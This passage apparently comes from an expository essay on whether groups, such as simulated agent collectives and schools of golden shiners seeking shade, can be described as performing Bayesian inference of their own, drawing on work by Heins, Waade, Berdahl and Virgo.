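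The members can reason poorly even when the group samples correctly from its model. Vera's sign depends only on Tom's, so when Tom counts it as evidence about frost, he is partly counting his own earlier sign again. The group's model describes how the signs vary together, such as how Vera's tends to go with Mara's. It would forecast the weather only if the signs tracked the weather in the same way.

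The match between the two levels is also fragile. It requires any two neighbors to trust each other equally, which Heins and colleagues think is often false in nature. Neighbors must also take turns revising their states. If Mara and Tom could see only each other's signs, their signs would match 80 percent of the time if they revised them one at a time, but only half the time if they always revised them together, because each would be responding to a sign the other was just changing. And if each agent assumed a separate hidden fact behind every neighbor's state, the group might not follow any simple model.

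Even when the group does perform inference, Heins and colleagues deny that it is an active inference agent, because it has no preferences and chooses no actions. They point out that this conflicts with the view that active inference agents are always made up of smaller active inference agents and always combine into larger ones.

### Fitting a model to a group's behavior

For most groups, nobody can derive the model mathematically. Waade and colleagues instead watched what a simulated group did and estimated the model that best explained its behavior, as a psychologist does with a human subject.

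The group played a three-armed bandit, a standard task named after slot machines, in which it chose one of three levers on each turn. One lever gave the preferred result 80 percent of the time, and the other two gave it 20 percent of the time. One member, acting as the group's senses, passed each result on to 4, 8, 16 or 100 internal members. Each internal member was an active inference agent that chose a lever as if it were playing alone. Another member collected these choices as votes and picked a lever for the group, with each lever's probability equal to its share of the votes.

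Waade and colleagues estimated one number for the group, its decisiveness, using only the results the group received and the levers it chose. An agent with a decisiveness of 0 chooses at random. At 1, it chooses each lever with the probability it has calculated for that lever, and at high values it always chooses the lever it rates best. They first tested the method on single agents whose decisiveness they knew, and it worked for values between 0 and 1. Above 1, behavior became so predictable that further increases hardly changed it, and the estimates clustered around 2 or 4 regardless of the true value. The experiments therefore used members with values between 0 and 1.

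| Experiment | How the group differed from the basic design | The group's estimated decisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Identical members | No difference | Equal to the members' |
| Varied decisiveness | Some members were more decisive than others | Rose with the members' average, but more slowly |
| Majority choice | The lever with the most votes always won | Rose much faster than the members' average, especially in large groups |
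| Varied preferences | Members wanted different results | Much lower than the members' |

Simple arithmetic explains most of this. Under proportional voting, the group's probability of choosing a lever is the average of its members' probabilities (a linear pool), so a group of identical members behaves like any one of them. When decisiveness varied, a few members had high values and most were below the average, which may be why the group's estimate was also below the average.

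Majority choice removes most of the members' randomness. Suppose each of 100 members picks the best lever half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. Under proportional voting, the group also picks the best lever half the time. If the lever with the most votes always wins, the group picks the best one more than 99 percent of the time, so it looks much more decisive to an observer than its members are.

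The experiment with varied preferences shows the reverse. If half the members want the usual result and choose the best lever for it 90 percent of the time, while the other half want the opposite result and choose the same lever 10 percent of the time, the group chooses it half the time. From outside, the group looks like one agent that has a clear goal but pursues it carelessly, although every member is choosing quite carefully. Waade and colleagues were estimating only decisiveness, so a conflict over goals could show up only as indecision. They note that an agent with no preference between the results would behave just like one with very low decisiveness, so we can't tell from behavior alone which description is right.

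They set the group's boundary by hand and, to keep the study short, didn't compare their model with others. The experiments are also limited as a test of whether a composite can have its own expectation, because all the members knew the true probabilities for each lever and the fitted model had the same knowledge built in. The experiments show that a group can act more or less firmly than its members do, but they don't show a group whose beliefs about the world differ from its members'.

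### How a school finds the dark

Waade and colleagues suggest fitting a model to a school of fish as if it were a single fish. Schools are a good test because experiments on real ones suggest that the group responds to something its members can't detect.

In the usual examples of collective intelligence, everyone has a rough idea of the answer and the errors cancel out. Princeton University's *The effective collective* (2013) cites a 1907 study in which the combined guesses of 787 people came very close to the weight of an ox. Berdahl, Torney and colleagues (2013), in *Emergent Sensing of Complex Environments by Mobile Animal Groups*, looked for a case where the members had no estimates to average. They put golden shiners in a shallow tank, alone or in groups of up to 256, and projected a pattern of light onto it. A dark patch moved through the pattern, and smaller random patches of shade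 made it harder to follow. An infrared camera recorded the fish in both light and dark.

Softbites' *Mob mentality improves animal sensing* describes how the researchers compared each fish's acceleration with the direction in which the water got darker fastest and the direction in which most of its neighbors lay. The fish turned toward their neighbors, particularly when the neighbors were all on one side, and responded much less to the direction of the shade. But they did respond to the brightness of the water where they were, swimming faster in bright water and slower in dark water.

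These two habits are enough to steer a school. When it swims along the edge of a dark patch, the fish on the dark side slow down and the others turn toward them, so the whole school turns into the shade. Fish that enter the patch also bunch up as they slow down, which attracts more fish. Larger groups spent more time in the dark, and simulated fish that followed only these two rules did the same. Researchers at the University of Bristol argued that fish in a big school are unlikely to know how many others there are, so the improvement must come from the group and not from any change in how each fish behaves.

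A later experiment confirmed only part of this. Puckett, Pokhrel and Giannini (2018), in *Collective gradient sensing in fish schools*, tested schools of 16 to 128 shiners and again found that individual fish followed their neighbors rather than the direction of the shade. But larger schools did no better than smaller ones. Puckett and colleagues think this was because their fish were slightly bigger, so a large school no longer fitted inside the dark patch. They also tested no schools smaller than 16, where extra members might have helped most.

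Rummy nose tetras did better than the shiners on the same test, and individual tetras turned toward darker water. A school that tracks shade well may therefore consist of fish that can sense the direction of the shade or fish that can't, and we have to study the individual fish to know which.

### Reading a direction from differences in speed

Heins (2026), in *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference*, asks what a school of shiners would be inferring if we described it as a Bayesian reasoner. The simulated fish follow the rules from the earlier study, and none estimates where the dark is. Each adjusts its speed to the local light level, aligns with its neighbors and moves toward them, but keeps its distance from fish that are very close.

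The information is in the differences between their speeds. Let θ be the darkness gradient, an arrow that points toward darker water and is longer where the light changes faster. For two fish at positions xᵢ and xⱼ,

vᵢ − vⱼ ≈ κ × θ · (xᵢ − xⱼ) + noise,

where κ is a negative number that measures how much a fish slows down as the water gets darker. The dot product picks out the part of the gradient that lies along the line between the two fish.

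Suppose that fish slow down by 1 centimeter per second for each unit of darkness. One fish is swimming at 12 centimeters per second and another, 10 centimeters to the east, is swimming at 10, so the water around the second fish must be 2 units darker. We can't infer the north–south gradient from these two fish, because they would have the same speeds whatever it was. If a third fish, 10 centimeters north of the first, is swimming at 11, the water there is 1 unit darker than at the first fish. The gradient then points toward darker water, about 27 degrees north of east. With more fish, noise in their individual speeds affects the estimate less.

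Heins divides the school into four overlapping circular patches: one in the middle, one in front and one on each side. The speeds in each patch give a bell curve over possible gradients, and multiplying the four curves gives a distribution for the whole school. This is the multiplicative pooling that Dietrich and List recommend for people with separate evidence. The patches serve as the members here, although no fish knows which patch it is in.

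The simulations covered seven school sizes, from 4 to 256 fish, with 64 runs for each. Heins measured accuracy by the cosine of the angle between the school's estimated gradient and the true one at its center, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.97 for schools of 64 fish, equivalent to a steady error of about 14 degrees, but only 0.54 for schools of 256, equivalent to about 57 degrees. Estimates for single patches stayed fairly accurate at every size, averaging between 0.76 and 0.96. A large school covers so much water that the direction of the dark differs from one side to the other, so there may be no single correct direction for the whole school.

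The estimates also become overconfident. If a distribution expresses the right amount of uncertainty, the squared error divided by the distribution's variance averages 1. For single patches, this ratio passed 1 at 32 fish and reached 2.98 at 128. The distribution for the whole school was much more overconfident. In one analysis of schools of 64, the region that should have contained the true gradient 95 percent of the time did so only 47 percent of the time.

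Part of the overconfidence arises because the overlapping patches share many fish, and multiplying their distributions counts the shared evidence twice. When Heins assigned each fish to only one patch, the patches' average ratio fell from 1.84 to 0.91. For the whole school it fell from about 16 to about 10, so most of the overconfidence remained. Fish in different patches also face different gradients, but the multiplication treats these gradients as the same.

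In a control experiment to check where the directional information came from, Heins shuffled the recorded speeds among nearby fish in schools of 64 before calculating the estimate. This kept the same speeds overall but no longer matched them to the right positions. The average cosine fell from 0.971 to 0.006, so the estimate depends on which fish are slow.

### The analyst's expectation or the school's

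The shuffling shows that the speeds contain information about the gradient, but not that the school uses it. The shuffle only changed the numbers in the analyst's calculation, while the fish swam exactly as before. We could similarly scatter 64 thermometers around Mara and Tom's orchard and calculate from their readings which way the cold air was moving, but that wouldn't mean the thermometers expected anything.

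Unlike the thermometers, a school moves, and it moves toward the dark. Heins therefore used the estimated gradient and the school's previous direction to predict its next heading. The predictions got worse as schools grew, even though larger schools spent more time in the dark. Heins also fitted a straight-line formula relating the accuracy of these predictions to how well schools of each size find shade. The formula explained about 90 percent of the variation, but the simulations used to test it had already been used to help choose the model's settings.

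Reading beliefs into any system calls for caution, because more than one reading may be consistent. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) defines when a reading is consistent. A reading assigns a probability distribution to each internal state of the system. Whenever an input moves the system to a new state, the distribution assigned to that state must be the one that Bayes' rule requires. Whether a reading meets this condition is a matter of fact, but if several do, we can't tell from the system's internal workings which is correct.

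One of their examples is a machine that stores only the difference between how often it has seen two kinds of event. Suppose Mara and Tom have a counter that goes up by one after each frosty night and down by one after each mild night. We can read it as weighing two hypotheses, that frost comes on 80 percent of nights or on 20 percent. Each frost multiplies the odds by 4 and each mild night divides them by 4, so only the difference matters. We can equally read it as weighing 60 percent against 40, with odds that change by a factor of 1.5. Both readings follow Bayes' rule exactly, but if the counter stands at −1, the first gives frost tonight a probability of 0.32 and the second gives it 0.48.

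The partnership's response to the counter can narrow this down. Frost protection breaks even at 0.4, so someone with the 80–20 reading would leave the heaters off at −1, while someone with the 60–40 reading would run them at every setting. If the partners always turn the heaters off at −1, the 80–20 reading explains why. But this inference works only because we know what protection costs them and what a frost would destroy. If we had to guess their values from the same behavior, we could keep the 60–40 reading by supposing that they break even at 0.49.

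Action alone, however, is weak evidence of inference. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that whenever a system can keep things within some acceptable range, an observer can consistently describe it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. This applies even to a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees. The beliefs may be trivial, and a different observer might attribute different ones. Virgo and colleagues hold that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system, though the patterns that make the description possible are real. Since some such description is nearly always available, being able to describe a school of fish as inferring something doesn't count for much unless the description explains or predicts something that a simpler one couldn't.

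### What would settle it

Heins proposes a test that resembles the requirement that pooling and learning give the same result in either order. We choose some physical feature of the school to represent its belief, such as a pattern in its members' speeds and positions. We can then let the school swim for a moment and read off its belief, or read off the belief first and update it by the rule of inference. If the two results agree across many situations, the school's own movements are carrying out the inference. Otherwise, the inference happens only in the analyst's calculations. Heins hasn't yet run this test. One obstacle is that the calculated estimate also depends on earlier moments, and nobody has identified what in the school would store that memory.

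An analyst could also test the model by fixing its settings, running new simulations with different patterns of light, and checking whether it still predicts where the school goes. Heins accepts that the account would be in doubt if its uncertainty failed to track its errors. By that standard, the overconfidence in large schools already counts against this version of the model, though a better treatment of overlapping evidence might correct it.

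An intervention on the fish would be more informative than one on the data. In a simulation, we could slow down the fish on one side of a school in evenly lit water. The school should turn toward that side, as if the water there were darker. But a much simpler account predicts the same turn, because if fish just swim toward their neighbors, a school swings toward its slower side. To support the claim about inference, we need a case where the two accounts predict different behavior.

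We could test whether a school holds an expectation by varying how uncertain its evidence is. Suppose we keep the average difference in speed between the two sides of the school the same but make the speeds within each side more erratic. Heins's model predicts a weaker turn, because the estimate of the gradient is less certain. A rule that depends only on which side is slower on average predicts no change. If real or simulated schools turned less, and by about the predicted amount, we would have a reason to attribute an uncertain expectation to the school and not just a tendency to turn.

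The school's history might matter too. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor leave open that a system's evolutionary history could favor one interpretation of it over another, as a designer's intentions might for a machine. *The evolution of distributed sensing and collective computation in animal populations* reports simulations in which fish evolve the ability to sense gradients through their neighbors, which suggests that the ability did not arise by chance. But selection in those simulations acts on selfish individuals, each of which benefits from how it responds to light and to other fish. This explains why the individual fish behave as they do, and the school could still have no expectation of its own.
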